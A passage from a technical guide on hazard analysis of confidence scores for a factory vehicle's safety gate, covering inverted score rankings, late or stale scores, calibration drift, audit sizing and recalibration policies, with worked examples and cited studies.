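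Waymo has worked on both. Its filing describes an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. The marking gives cars information they lacked, so they can justifiably be more certain. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes the company's Chinmay Jain as saying that cars in a marked region don't need to ask at all. This removes the delay but also a human check, so safety depends on the cars' own judgement at dark signals.

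### Staff who learn to ignore the gate

With the underconfident map, fewer than 5% of the vehicle's stops prevent a wrong go, down from 16%. Staff who walk over to a stopped vehicle and find a clear path 19 times out of 20 may start to release it without looking, or disable the gate.

If they released 16% of the stops without looking, the number of wrong goes would rise to the calibrated total of 230. This comparison assumes that they check every stop when the scores are calibrated. If they released the same share of stops without looking in both cases, the underconfident vehicle would still have fewer wrong goes, so the danger depends on whether frequent false alarms make people less attentive.

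Hospital prescribing systems provide some evidence. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 warnings about drugs and patients' kidney function over three years. Those who received more than 20 warnings overrode 90.5%, and the others overrode 70% on average. Reviewers examined 289 overrides and judged 29.4% appropriate.

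The difference between the two groups fits the idea that people learn to ignore frequent warnings, but doesn't prove it, because doctors who saw more warnings may have had different patients, for whom more of the warnings were unnecessary. The share of appropriate overrides is also unusually low compared with the range of 29.4% to 100% in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies. Still, override rates in the review ran from 46.2% to 96.2%, so a release rate of 16% in the factory would not be surprising.

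### Limits on stops, capacity and changes to the threshold

The design intent should limit the stop rate, for example to 70 stops (7%) in any 1,000 "clear" answers. With calibrated scores the team expects about 50 stops, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 70. The underconfident map would cause about 200. The vehicle covers 1,000 stretches in about 25 minutes of driving, and nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong to check the limit.

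A high stop rate may mean that the scores are too low, or that the model has become less accurate, for example because of a dirty lens. The team should check a sample of the stopped answers before changing anything. Of 200 answers with a score of 0.90, about 20 should be wrong if the scores are well calibrated, but only about six would be wrong with the underconfident map.

The team should size the fallback for events that stop many vehicles at once. Suppose a factory has 20 vehicles that each need help 5% of the time. Four operators would almost always be enough if the vehicles needed help independently, because more than four would be waiting at once only about 0.3% of the time. But when the lamps fail, all 20 stop together. Vehicles can also block each other, as Stanford CIS noted about the robotaxis in San Francisco, so operators may have to release them in a particular order. If the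 factory cannot afford 20 operators, it needs a plan for clearing the important aisles first and withdrawing the other vehicles.

The factory needs a rule about who may change the threshold or bypass the gate. Shift staff should be able to report excessive stops and drive a stuck vehicle out by hand, at walking pace and with the path in view. A named engineer should approve any new threshold after checking outcomes on both sides of it, and record the consequences that justify it. Any bypass should expire automatically at the end of the shift, because staff who are used to a vehicle that doesn't stop have little reason to switch the gate back on.

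## Scores that rank wrong answers above right ones (guideword Reverse)

Reverse is the deviation in which wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones. A gate that passes only the highest-scoring answers then has a higher error rate among those answers than among all the answers it receives. More and Less, by contrast, concern the values of the scores, which a new calibration map can often correct.

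### Global inversion, local inversion and no information

AUROC is the probability that a right answer outscores a wrong one. An inversion is global if AUROC is below 0.5 over all answers, and local if it is below 0.5 within some subgroup but above 0.5 overall. At 0.5, the order of the scores carries no information about which answers are right. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) calls a signal below 0.5 "antipredictive".

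An inverted score is more useful than an uninformative one because reversing the ranking raises an AUROC of 0.1 to 0.9 but leaves an AUROC of 0.5 unchanged.

Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, found both faults among 20 language models. Each model answered 524 questions, then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. DeepSeek-R1 kept 18.1% of its answers. Of those, 25.3% were right, compared with 98.6% of the answers it withdrew. Its AUROC was 0.031, an almost complete inversion. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers, and 94.3% of those were right, compared with 94.4% of the ones it withdrew. Its AUROC was 0.522, so its choices were close to useless as a confidence score.

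Cacioli doesn't establish why DeepSeek-R1's choices came out backwards. A reversal this complete might mean the model misread the two options, in which case different wording could remove it. The result comes from one benchmark and one way of asking, so it is weak evidence about the model's confidence in general.

An AUROC just below 0.5 also takes some judgement to interpret. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited Apple's on-device language model, which stated an average confidence of 98.8% on factual questions. Its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.471, with a 95% interval from 0.456 to 0.485. This is technically an inversion, but reversing the scores would only raise the AUROC to 0.529, so an engineer should treat them as uninformative.

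### Uncertainty sent in place of confidence

The simplest cause of global inversion is a mistake at an interface. Many programs output an uncertainty, such as the spread of an ensemble's answers, where a higher number means the answer is more likely to be wrong. If a developer connects this output to a program that expects confidence, every comparison between two answers is reversed. Developers may have several numbers to choose from, as some of the models in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) return both a probability for the selected answer and a separate confidence value.

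If the example vehicle's link carried one minus the score, the gate would receive 0.001, 0.01, 0.10 and 0.40. All are below the threshold, so the vehicle would never move and somebody would soon find the fault. The same mistake is more dangerous if it happens before the calibration map. Suppose the raw output runs from 0 to 10 and the map gives 0.999 to anything above 8. If a software update replaces that output with an uncertainty on the same scale, the map will give 0.999 to the most uncertain answers, and the gate will pass them. The team might also find this fault under the guideword Other than, but the full row belongs under Reverse because the gate receives valid scores in the wrong order.

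### Misleading features

Local inversion can arise when a model relies on a feature that usually goes with the right answer but sometimes goes with a wrong one. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, describe a model that looks for fluid around the lung in chest x-rays. Doctors usually treat the fluid with a chest tube, so the model can learn to look for the tube instead. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

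A simple model in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) helps to explain why the scores can be highest where the model is wrong. It has two features with random noise of standard deviation 1. The genuine feature $z_c$ averages $+\mu_c$ for one answer and $-\mu_c$ for the other. The misleading feature $z_s$ averages $\pm\mu_s$ and agrees with the genuine one in an easy subgroup but has the opposite sign in a hard one. The best score for the easy subgroup is

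$$w = \mu_s z_s + \mu_c z_c,$$

where a positive $w$ favours the first answer. When the first answer is right, $w$ averages $\mu_s^2 + \mu_c^2$ in the easy subgroup and $\mu_c^2 - \mu_s^2$ in the hard one. If the misleading feature is stronger, the second average is negative and most answers are wrong. With $\mu_s = 2$ and $\mu_c = 1$, for example, 98.7% of answers are right in the easy subgroup and 9% in the hard one. Among answers with a probability above 0.98, the figures are 99.9% and 2%. Keeping only the confident answers helps the easy subgroup and makes the hard one worse.

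Jones and colleagues prove a more general version. They define an answer's margin as its confidence if the answer is right and the negative of its confidence if the answer is wrong. If a subgroup's margins follow a symmetric bell-shaped curve, raising the threshold improves accuracy when at least half of the subgroup's answers are right and reduces it when fewer than half are.

They tested ordinary models on five data sets with known misleading features. In one, the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of faces, and the misleading feature was gender. As they raised the threshold, overall accuracy rose but accuracy in the worst group fell steadily. In three other data sets, including the x-rays, the worst group's accuracy rose over part of the range and fell over the rest. In the fifth, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half of the cases,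 while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

So a misleading feature doesn't always cause inversion. A team also can't rule out inversion just because most answers in a subgroup are right. The worst groups in the x-ray data and in a set of bird photographs had accuracies above 50%, but their margins were lopsided, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Novelty scores that favour unfamiliar inputs

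Engineers sometimes lower a confidence score when the input looks unlike the training data. They can measure this with a generative model, which learns how probable different pictures are. The method relies on unfamiliar pictures getting a lower probability than familiar ones, but *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that they can get a higher one.

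They trained a generative model called Glow on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured bits per dimension, which is lower for more probable pictures. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389, so the model assigned higher probability to the unfamiliar pictures than to the familiar ones. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. The effect did not occur when they trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10.

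According to Nalisnick and colleagues, this happens because the two sets of pictures have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less. For example, if a model has learned a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, new data with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 will lie closer to the peak and have a higher average log-probability than the training data. The researchers could also make pictures more probable by turning them greyer, and completely uniform pictures were the most probable.

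This would matter if the factory's engineers used such a model to detect unusual pictures. A plastic sheet over the lens might produce an almost uniform grey picture, which the novelty score could rate as more normal than any picture of an aisle. Ranking unfamiliar pictures above familiar ones also ranks wrong answers above right ones if the main model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar pictures and the gate relies on the novelty score. The experiments used small models from 2018, and Nalisnick and colleagues note that other measures and training methods detect unfamiliar pictures. The engineers should therefore test their own novelty score on a covered lens, a blank wall and other plain scenes.

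### Calibration methods that weaken the ranking

Label smoothing and mixup, which can make scores too low, can also worsen their ranking. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained networks with these and other calibration methods and measured how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, mixup reduced the ECE from 4.14% to 2.97% but also reduced the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.869. Label smoothing reduced the AUROC to 0.819.

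Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found the same harm from label smoothing across a range of larger tasks. They trace it to label smoothing holding down the largest raw output more strongly when the answer is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong. This brings the scores of right and wrong answers closer together.

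These methods weaken the ranking but don't invert it, since an AUROC of 0.819 is still far above 0.5. They belong under Reverse only if they push AUROC below the limit in the design intent. Still, they are a reason to measure AUROC again after any change made to improve calibration.

### How common inversion is in language models

Recent tests of language models mostly find that right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), the confidence percentages stated by two models had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, though on only 99 trivia questions each. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six models that assign a probability to each option, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.784 to 0.901. Even so, between 1.7% and 10.8% of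 the answers with a probability of at least 0.90 were wrong, depending on the model.

Cacioli's results are less encouraging. The 14 models that passed his screening had an average AUROC of 0.624, and several fell below 0.5 on one type of task. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, had an AUROC of 0.717 overall but 0.485 on 72 questions about planning ahead. The lower score may be due to chance, because at the model's overall accuracy only about five of the 72 answers would be wrong.

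Stated confidence may rank answers poorly because it measures something other than correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the confidence stated by four models predicted whether they would later commit to an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. He then removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with the models' calibrated output probabilities. What remained still predicted commitment but had almost no relation to correctness. This would explain a score that is unrelated to correctness better than one that ranks wrong answers above right ones.

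### The vehicle with a local inversion

Suppose the vehicle's model has learned that an even grey surface means an empty floor. In one loading aisle, grey plastic sheets sometimes lie flat and sometimes cover a pallet. The model answers "clear" for 1,000 stretches with sheets, but 400 of them are blocked. These answers should score 0.60 but get 0.999, because the sheets look more even than the floor. Another 1,000 stretches in the same aisle have bright new floor markings, and the model's answers for them should score 0.999 but get 0.60. The model gives no other answers in this aisle, and the rest of the factory is unaffected.

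| Per 100,000 "clear" answers | Calibrated scores | Local inversion | Local inversion, threshold raised to 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the gate passes | 95,000 | 95,000 | 80,000 |
| Wrong goes | 230 | 629 | 479 |
| Needless stops | 4,200 | 4,599 | 19,449 |
| Total cost, in needless stops | 15,700 | 36,049 | 43,399 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.80% | 0.80% |
| AUROC | 0.926 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Several of the earlier checks fail to detect this. The 2,000 answers have exchanged scores, so the histogram is unchanged and no value is missing from the log. The average score still equals the accuracy, and the vehicle stops exactly as often as it should. The ECE of 0.80% also looks small. One model in the rheumatology tests had a much higher ECE, 33.1%, but a respectable AUROC of 0.811.

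The overall AUROC of 0.693 is poor but well above 0.5. Among the 2,000 affected answers, it fell from 0.81 before the exchange to 0.19 after it. Of the roughly 641,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer in this group, only 600 now have the right answer scored higher, and 241,000 are ties.

Counting the wrong goes does reveal a problem, because the scores imply 230 and there are 629. But the overconfident map caused 630, so the team cannot tell from this count whether the fault is More or Reverse. They can tell by checking the stopped answers. If the scores were accurate, about 40% of the answers with a score of 0.60 would be wrong, but only one in 1,000 is. If staff checked 20 of them, they would expect to find about eight blocked stretches and would probably find none.

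Raising the threshold to 0.995 was a reasonable first step against the overconfident map, but it makes the total cost worse when the scores are inverted. It lets through 479 wrong goes, compared with 80 if the scores were calibrated, because 400 of the mistakes have the highest possible score.

### Why a new calibration map cannot restore the order

Like temperature scaling, any increasing calibration map $f$ leaves the ranking unchanged. If a wrong answer scores $s_w$ and a right one scores $s_r$, then

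$$s_w > s_r \quad \text{implies} \quad f(s_w) > f(s_r).$$

A strictly increasing map keeps the order of every pair of scores, so the AUROC stays the same. A non-decreasing map, which may give two different scores the same value, can turn some misordered pairs into ties, but it can't rank the right answer above the wrong one.

Refitting the vehicle's map in this way merges 0.60 and 0.90 into 0.92, leaves 0.99 unchanged and lowers 0.999 to 0.994. This is the best map that never reverses two scores, and it makes the scores perfectly calibrated on this record, with an ECE of zero. The result is misleading because the gate still passes exactly the same answers as before, including all 629 wrong ones.

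The engineers can correct a global inversion with a decreasing map, such as replacing each score $s$ with $1-s$. This reverses the order of every pair and turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$. If an interface had reversed all the vehicle's scores, the map would take the AUROC from 0.074 back to 0.926. The engineers should find the cause first, because if a supplier later corrects the interface, the engineers' map will reverse the scores again.

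The same change would make a local inversion worse. It would correct the ranking in the loading aisle but reverse it for the other 98,000 answers, and the overall AUROC would fall from 0.693 to 0.307. Even remapping each of the four scores separately would hardly help. Raising 0.60 to 0.999 would avoid 999 needless stops, but the 400 dangerous answers would still share a score with more than 79,000 right ones.

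Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, reach a similar conclusion for models in general. They define ranking error as the accuracy lost by keeping the answers a score ranks highest instead of the same number of the most reliable answers. At the vehicle's gate, this error is 399 extra mistakes in 95,000 answers, or 0.42 percentage points. In their experiments, calibration that preserves order did little to reduce ranking error, but scores that drew on more of the model's internal features reduced it.

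### A second source of information

A separate calibration map for the loading aisle would be enough, as in the aisle with glass doors. It would swap 0.999 and 0.60, and the number of wrong goes would return to 230. But if sheets appeared in other aisles, location would no longer identify the affected answers, and the vehicle would need a sensor that measures height, such as a laser scanner.

Another option is to train a separate confidence model. Corbière and colleagues trained a second network to predict, from the main model's internal features, the probability that the main model had given to the true answer. That probability tends to be low when the main model's answer is wrong. The second network separated right answers from wrong ones better than the usual score on all their data sets. However, Zhu and colleagues note that this kind of network may have few mistakes to learn from if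 the main model gets nearly every training picture right. The second network also can't help if the main model's internal features are the same for a grey sheet and a grey floor.

Engineers can also retrain the main model. Jones and colleagues used group DRO, a method that reduces the training loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Accuracy then became more similar across groups, and the worst group's accuracy rose consistently as the researchers kept fewer answers. The method needs training pictures with group labels, so somebody has to know about the sheets beforehand. For language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports that further training raised the AUROC of three sizes of model to about 0.75.

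### Plotting error against the share of answers kept

The most direct test for inversion is to plot the error rate against the share of answers kept. An engineer sorts the answers by score, keeps a share from the top, calculates what fraction of those are wrong, and repeats this for smaller and smaller shares. As fewer answers remain, the error rate falls if the score is sound, stays roughly flat if it is uninformative, and rises if it is inverted.

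DeepSeek-R1 is an extreme example from Cacioli's test. Its error rate was 14.7% over all answers, 44.9% over the most confident 30%, and 88.7% over the most confident 10%.

For the vehicle, the team has to draw a curve for each aisle as well as for the whole factory.

| Scores kept | Share of all answers | Error, calibrated | Error, local inversion | Share of loading aisle | Error in loading aisle |
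|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1.03% | 1.03% | 100% | 20% |
| 0.90 and above | 99% | 0.64% | 1.04% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.99 and above | 95% | 0.24% | 0.66% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.999 | 80% | 0.10% | 0.60% | 50% | 40% |

The last two columns cover the loading aisle, where the scores are inverted and the error doubles. Over the whole record, the error still falls from 1.03% to 0.60%, apart from a slight rise at the first step that could easily be mistaken for chance.

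The overall figures would look even better if the inversion were smaller. If only 100 answers in each direction had the wrong score, the AUROC would be 0.903 and about 120 of the answers scored 0.999 would be wrong. Both figures are within the limits of the design intent, although the vehicle would make 40 more wrong goes than it should. The intent's requirement for each aisle covers only the score 0.99. The team should extend it to 0.999 and require the error in each aisle to fall as the gate keeps fewer answers.

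The curves are hard to read for small subgroups, especially at the end where few answers remain. In Cacioli's test, the small model Gemma 3 1B had an AUROC of 0.483, but its accuracy appeared to rise from 60.3% to 81.1% when he kept only the top 10% of its answers. He attributes this to the model's low overall accuracy and doesn't count it as a real improvement. A team that draws curves for 20 aisles will find some that rise by chance, so it should collect more outcomes from those aisles before changing anything.

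The test also depends on choosing the right subgroups. If the team had divided the record by time of day, each part would have contained a few answers from the loading aisle among many sound ones, and every curve could have looked normal. The team can also check what the highest-scoring wrong answers have in common. In this example, 400 of the 479 wrong answers with a score of 0.999 would show a grey sheet.

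## Out-of-date scores and calibration (guidewords Late and Early)

A confidence score can be accurate when the camera takes the picture and still mislead the gate a few seconds later. The guideword Late covers a score that arrives after the vehicle has had to act, an old score that a program reuses, and a calibration map that predates current conditions. A clock is enough to detect the first two, but an old map is harder to detect because the scores it produces are new and look normal.

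### Late and held scores

Abrecht and colleagues point out that a late prediction can have the same effect as a false one. Suppose a score normally reaches the gate 0.3 seconds after the picture, and a busy processor adds another 0.3 seconds. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle travels 0.6 metres further during the added delay, which leaves it 1.8 metres from the stretch when it needs 2 metres to stop. If the score is 0.60, the vehicle brakes but stops 0.2 metres inside the stretch. With steady braking, it would hit a pallet at the near edge at about 0.6 metres per second.

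The result also depends on what the gate does while it waits. If the vehicle keeps rolling until a low score arrives, the delay causes a wrong go. If the vehicle brakes unless a passing score has arrived within 0.5 seconds, the same delay causes a stop, usually a needless one. The team should look at the slowest scores as well as the average. If the average is 0.3 seconds but 1% of scores take longer than 0.5 seconds, a factory with 10,000 "clear" answers a day has 100 late scores.

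A held score causes trouble when the vehicle has to wait. Suppose it photographs a stretch, gets a score of 0.99, and then stands at a junction while another vehicle passes. Other vehicles put a pallet down in this stretch once every ten minutes on average, though never within 2 seconds of the picture. After a further $t$ seconds, the probability that the stretch is still clear is

$$0.99 \times e^{-t/600},$$

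which falls below the gate's threshold when $t$ is about 6. A score of 0.999 lasts for about 11 seconds. The 2-second expiry in the design intent is stricter than this, but it has the advantage that nobody needs to know how often pallets appear.

The usual safeguard is to timestamp each score and have the gate reject old ones. The timestamp has to record when the picture was taken. If a program stamps the score when it sends it, a picture that waited 3 seconds in a queue produces a score that looks new. The camera and gate clocks also need to agree. If the camera's clock is one second ahead, a gate with a 2-second limit will accept scores up to 3 seconds old.

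### Scores that come too early

Early applies when the gate uses a score before the evidence behind it is complete. Suppose the model examines each picture at low resolution, sends a provisional score, and then examines the picture in full. A low box may show up only on the second pass, so a gate that acts on the provisional score could allow driving at 0.99 when the final score would have been 0.60. Language models have a similar problem, because a program can ask for their confidence before or after they reason through a question. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to give both figures, and the change from the first to the second was more negative for wrong answers than for right ones. A program that reads only the first figure can't use that change to spot likely errors. The engineers can mark provisional scores so that the gate waits for the final one, but it can wait only 0.5 seconds, so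 the final score may arrive too late.

### Which changes leave a calibration map valid

Three things can change after the engineers fit a calibration map: the pictures the vehicle takes, how often stretches are blocked, and how likely a stretch is to be blocked given a particular picture of it.

If only the mix of pictures changes, the map can stay valid. Suppose the vehicle spends more time in well-lit aisles, so 90% of its answers score 0.999 instead of 80%. The groups change size, but each is right as often as before. The aisle with glass doors is an exception, because its answers that score 0.99 are right only 93% of the time, compared with 99.7% elsewhere. If that aisle's share of the 0.99 group rose from 10% to 30%, the group would be right only 97.7% of the time and the gate should no longer pass it, even though nothing has changed within either part of the factory.

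A change in how often stretches are blocked makes the map wrong in a predictable way. For a picture $x$, the odds that the stretch is clear are

$$\frac{P(\text{clear} \mid x)}{P(\text{blocked} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{clear})}{P(x \mid \text{blocked})} \times \frac{P(\text{clear})}{P(\text{blocked})}.$$

If clear and blocked stretches look the same as before but the overall odds of a clear stretch halve, the correct odds for every picture also halve. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, so the correct odds are now 49.5 to 1, a probability of 0.9802, just below the threshold. The order of the scores stays the same, and the engineers can correct all of them by subtracting $\ln 2$ from each logit. Statisticians call this intercept-only recalibration. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* used it for a model that predicts coronary aneurysms in patients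 with Kawasaki disease, after the model was applied to groups from two cities in which 2.4% and 9.7% of patients had the outcome.

No such general correction exists when the relation between picture and outcome changes. Suppose the factory replaces its wooden pallets with grey ones that match the floor. Some pictures that used to mean an empty aisle now mean a pallet. The scores may be wrong by different amounts, and they may be in the wrong order. Measuring the errors requires new outcomes.

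Monitoring the scores alone can miss this change completely. The model and the map calculate each score from the picture alone, so if the mix of pictures stays the same, the histogram, the average score and the stop rate also stay the same, however many of the answers become wrong. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a method that estimates calibration without outcomes, from summaries of new patients' data such as the average risk score. The method can't detect a change that leaves those summaries the same.

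A model's scores can be badly calibrated even when the usual signs are reassuring. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* applied a finished model to 152 later patients. Neither the model's six inputs nor the frequency of the outcome differed significantly from before, and the AUROC was 0.88. But the calibration slope, the factor by which the logits should be multiplied, was 0.58 instead of 1, so the scores were far too extreme. The relation between inputs and outcome may have changed, but a model fitted too closely to its original data could also give this slope.

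### Drift in models already in use

Hospitals have some of the longest records of how calibration changes. Sharon Davis's team at Vanderbilt University built seven models to predict acute kidney injury from patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, and tested them on the next nine years of admissions. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) reports that the models kept their ability to rank patients but overestimated the risk. The overestimate grew over time for the regression models and stayed small for the random forest and the neural network. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the AUROCs stayed around 0.75 while the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The falling rate was strongly linked to the growing overestimate, as expected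 from the formula for the odds. Changes in the relation between inputs and outcome coincided with differences between the models. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) reports that models of 30-day mortality also kept their ability to rank patients but lost calibration.

Van Calster and colleagues give a starker example in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By the end the model predicted almost three times as many deaths as occurred, yet its AUROC showed no systematic decline. These models score the probability of harm, but the vehicle's score is the probability of a clear path, so the equivalent fault would be a score that is too low (guideword Less).

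More recent work suggests that this remains common. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation, which did not change the models or their thresholds. Calibration drifted in all four, often before a detectable change in ranking. Missing inputs and late data gave earlier warning than outcomes did, because outcomes took time to reach the records. Four anonymous systems in one organisation can't show how often this happens elsewhere, but they suggest that a team should log delays and gaps in the data even where each one seems harmless.

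A model can also change while the world stays the same. Companies that provide language models online replace them with new versions, and a calibration map fitted to one version may not suit the next. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of versions on how severely they mark essays. Severity shifted in all five pairs, with no consistent direction. Anthropic's Sonnet agreed better with other ratings after one update and worse after the next. This is indirect evidence, because the study measured marks and not confidence, but it gives little reason to assume that a calibration map will still be accurate after an update.

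The researchers also kept sending the models fixed test questions, and found within hours that a provider had restricted access to an older version. The factory could do the same by running 1,000 stored pictures through the vehicle after every software update. If any raw output changes, the engineers should check the map again. This test detects only changes to the model, since the stored pictures never show a grey pallet.

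### When errors double and the scores stay the same

Suppose the grey pallets double the share of wrong answers in every group, while the model gives the same scores as before.

| Score | "Clear" answers | Wrong before | Wrong after | Share right after | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 80,000 | 80 | 160 | 0.998 | Go |
| 0.99 | 15,000 | 150 | 300 | 0.98 | Go |
| 0.90 | 4,000 | 400 | 800 | 0.80 | Stop |
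| 0.60 | 1,000 | 400 | 800 | 0.20 | Stop |
| All | 100,000 | 1,030 | 2,060 | 0.9794 | |

The number of wrong goes rises from 230 to 460, although the vehicle stops exactly as often as before and the AUROC improves from 0.926 to 0.930. The full worksheet row belongs under More, with a reference under Late.

The answers with a score of 0.99 are now right 98% of the time. This is below the unrounded threshold of 0.9804, so the vehicle should stop for them, though by a narrow margin. The total loss, measured in needless stops, has risen from 15,700 to 26,400. If the engineers refit the map, the gate will pass only the top group. Wrong goes will fall to 160, but the vehicle will stop 20,000 times instead of 5,000, and the total loss will be 26,100. Perfect recalibration thus removes only 300 of the 10,700 increase. The rest comes from the model getting worse at its task, and the factory can reverse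 it only by retraining the model, adding a sensor or going back to the wooden pallets.

### How long an audit takes to notice

The team can detect the doubling by checking a sample of the vehicle's decisions against what was in the aisle. Suppose the factory has 10,000 "clear" answers a day and staff audit 200 of the "go" decisions. The share of "go" decisions that are wrong is 0.24% (230 of every 95,000) before the change and 0.48% after it.

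Let $m$ be the number of wrong goes that the audit would normally find over some period, so that it finds $2m$ on average after the doubling. The square root of a count of rare events has a standard deviation of about 0.5, whatever its average. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the change, the two square roots must be 1.645 + 0.842 standard deviations apart:

$$\sqrt{2m} - \sqrt{m} = 0.5 \times (1.645 + 0.842) = 1.24$$

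This gives $m = 9$. At the normal rate, the audit needs about 3,720 goes to find nine wrong ones, which takes roughly 19 days. The doubling causes 23 extra wrong goes a day, so about 430 will occur before the team notices.

Choosing which answers to audit greatly reduces the number of checks needed. If staff spent all 200 daily checks on goes with a score of 0.99, where the error rises from 1% to 2%, they would need only 900 checks, or four and a half days, and there would be about 100 extra wrong goes. Checking stops works even better, because staff have to go to a stopped vehicle anyway and the share of real obstacles at a score of 0.90 rises from 10% to 20%. About 90 such stops are enough, and the factory has 400 a day. Both shortcuts work only if the change affects the answers that staff check. If the grey pallets caused mistakes only among answers with a score of 0.999, the stops would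 look normal.

Outcomes can also arrive late or be misleading. A model that predicts death within 30 days of surgery gets no complete outcomes for a month. A week's delay in the factory's audit results would add about 160 wrong goes. Van Calster and colleagues describe how acting on a prediction can change the outcome. When doctors successfully treat the patients a model marks as high-risk, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. The factory would get the same bias if staff moved a pallet out of the way and then recorded the stretch as clear.

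### Checking every day without constant false alarms

The 19-day figure assumes that the team tests once, at the end of the period. If the team tested each day's results separately at the 5% level, and the days were independent, it would have an even chance of a false alarm within 14 days. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that such daily checks will almost certainly produce a false alarm within a year, even if calibration never changes.

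One alternative is a CUSUM chart, which adds up evidence from successive outcomes. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) uses one to compare how well outcomes fit calibrated scores with how well they fit scores that have lost calibration. To detect a doubled error rate at a score of 0.99, the vehicle's chart would add $\ln(0.02/0.01)$, or 0.69, for each wrong answer and subtract 0.01 for each right one, never going below zero. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, so several mistakes close together can trigger one before a fixed monitoring period would end.

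Farran's method, PITMonitor, limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. He tested it on 10,000 artificial data streams for each of three kinds of change. It detected the change in 96.2% of streams, after an average of 77 observations for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the data and spread. An older detector, ADWIN, needed only 27, 27 and 115, and had few false alarms in this test, but it has no comparable guarantee for unlimited monitoring. These delays don't apply to the vehicle, because Farran's model predicted a continuous quantity, and each such observation contains far more information than another correct "clear". PITMonitor also reacts to improvements in calibration, so somebody has to check whether calibration got better or worse before acting on an alarm.

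### Recalibrating on a schedule or after an alarm

Scheduled recalibration is simple and doesn't depend on an alarm. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration did better than the other strategies it tested. But very frequent recalibration needs enough outcomes. Suppose the engineers refit the vehicle's map every night on that day's 200 audits, all from answers with a score of 0.99. On average two should be wrong, but about one day in seven, four or more will be wrong by chance. The new map would then give the group a score of 0.98 or less, and the vehicle would stop for 1,500 answers the next day although nothing had changed. If the engineers used a week of audits instead, these false stops would almost never happen. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes the same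 trade-off for COVID-19 patients. Models fitted to a short period follow changes quickly but have few cases to learn from. The paper's models used the most recent 2,000 patients.

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared schedules and triggers on 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans from before 2010 and tested it on each year from 2010 to 2018. The last column gives the average year-to-year change in AUROC plus ECE.

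| Policy | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.035 | 0.608 | 0.032 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.026 | 0.608 | 0.042 |
| Retrain every year | 0.025 | 0.661 | 0.031 |
| Update when drift passes a limit | 0.032 | 0.641 | 0.029 |

Yearly recalibration improved the average ECE but made it less steady. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that the new maps were fitted too closely to random variation. The data average over 100,000 loans a year, so it seems at least as likely that each map was a year out of date. The triggered policy looks efficient, with one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years, but Rahman and Tabassum chose its limits using the same nine years, and the uncertainty ranges for the yearly change overlap. The table is stronger evidence against recalibrating on a fixed schedule than for any particular trigger.

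Triggered updates can also help on average but harm a subgroup. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied 1.74 million operations at veterans' hospitals. They trained models on cases from 2013 and, over the next ten years, recalibrated them whenever a detector found that calibration had worsened. They recalibrated the mortality model twice and the readmission model six times, which suggests that one schedule would not have suited both. Where a performance gap had developed between groups defined by race or sex, the updates closed it in some cases and widened it in others. In the factory, a new map fitted to all the aisles could make the scores worse in the aisle with glass doors.

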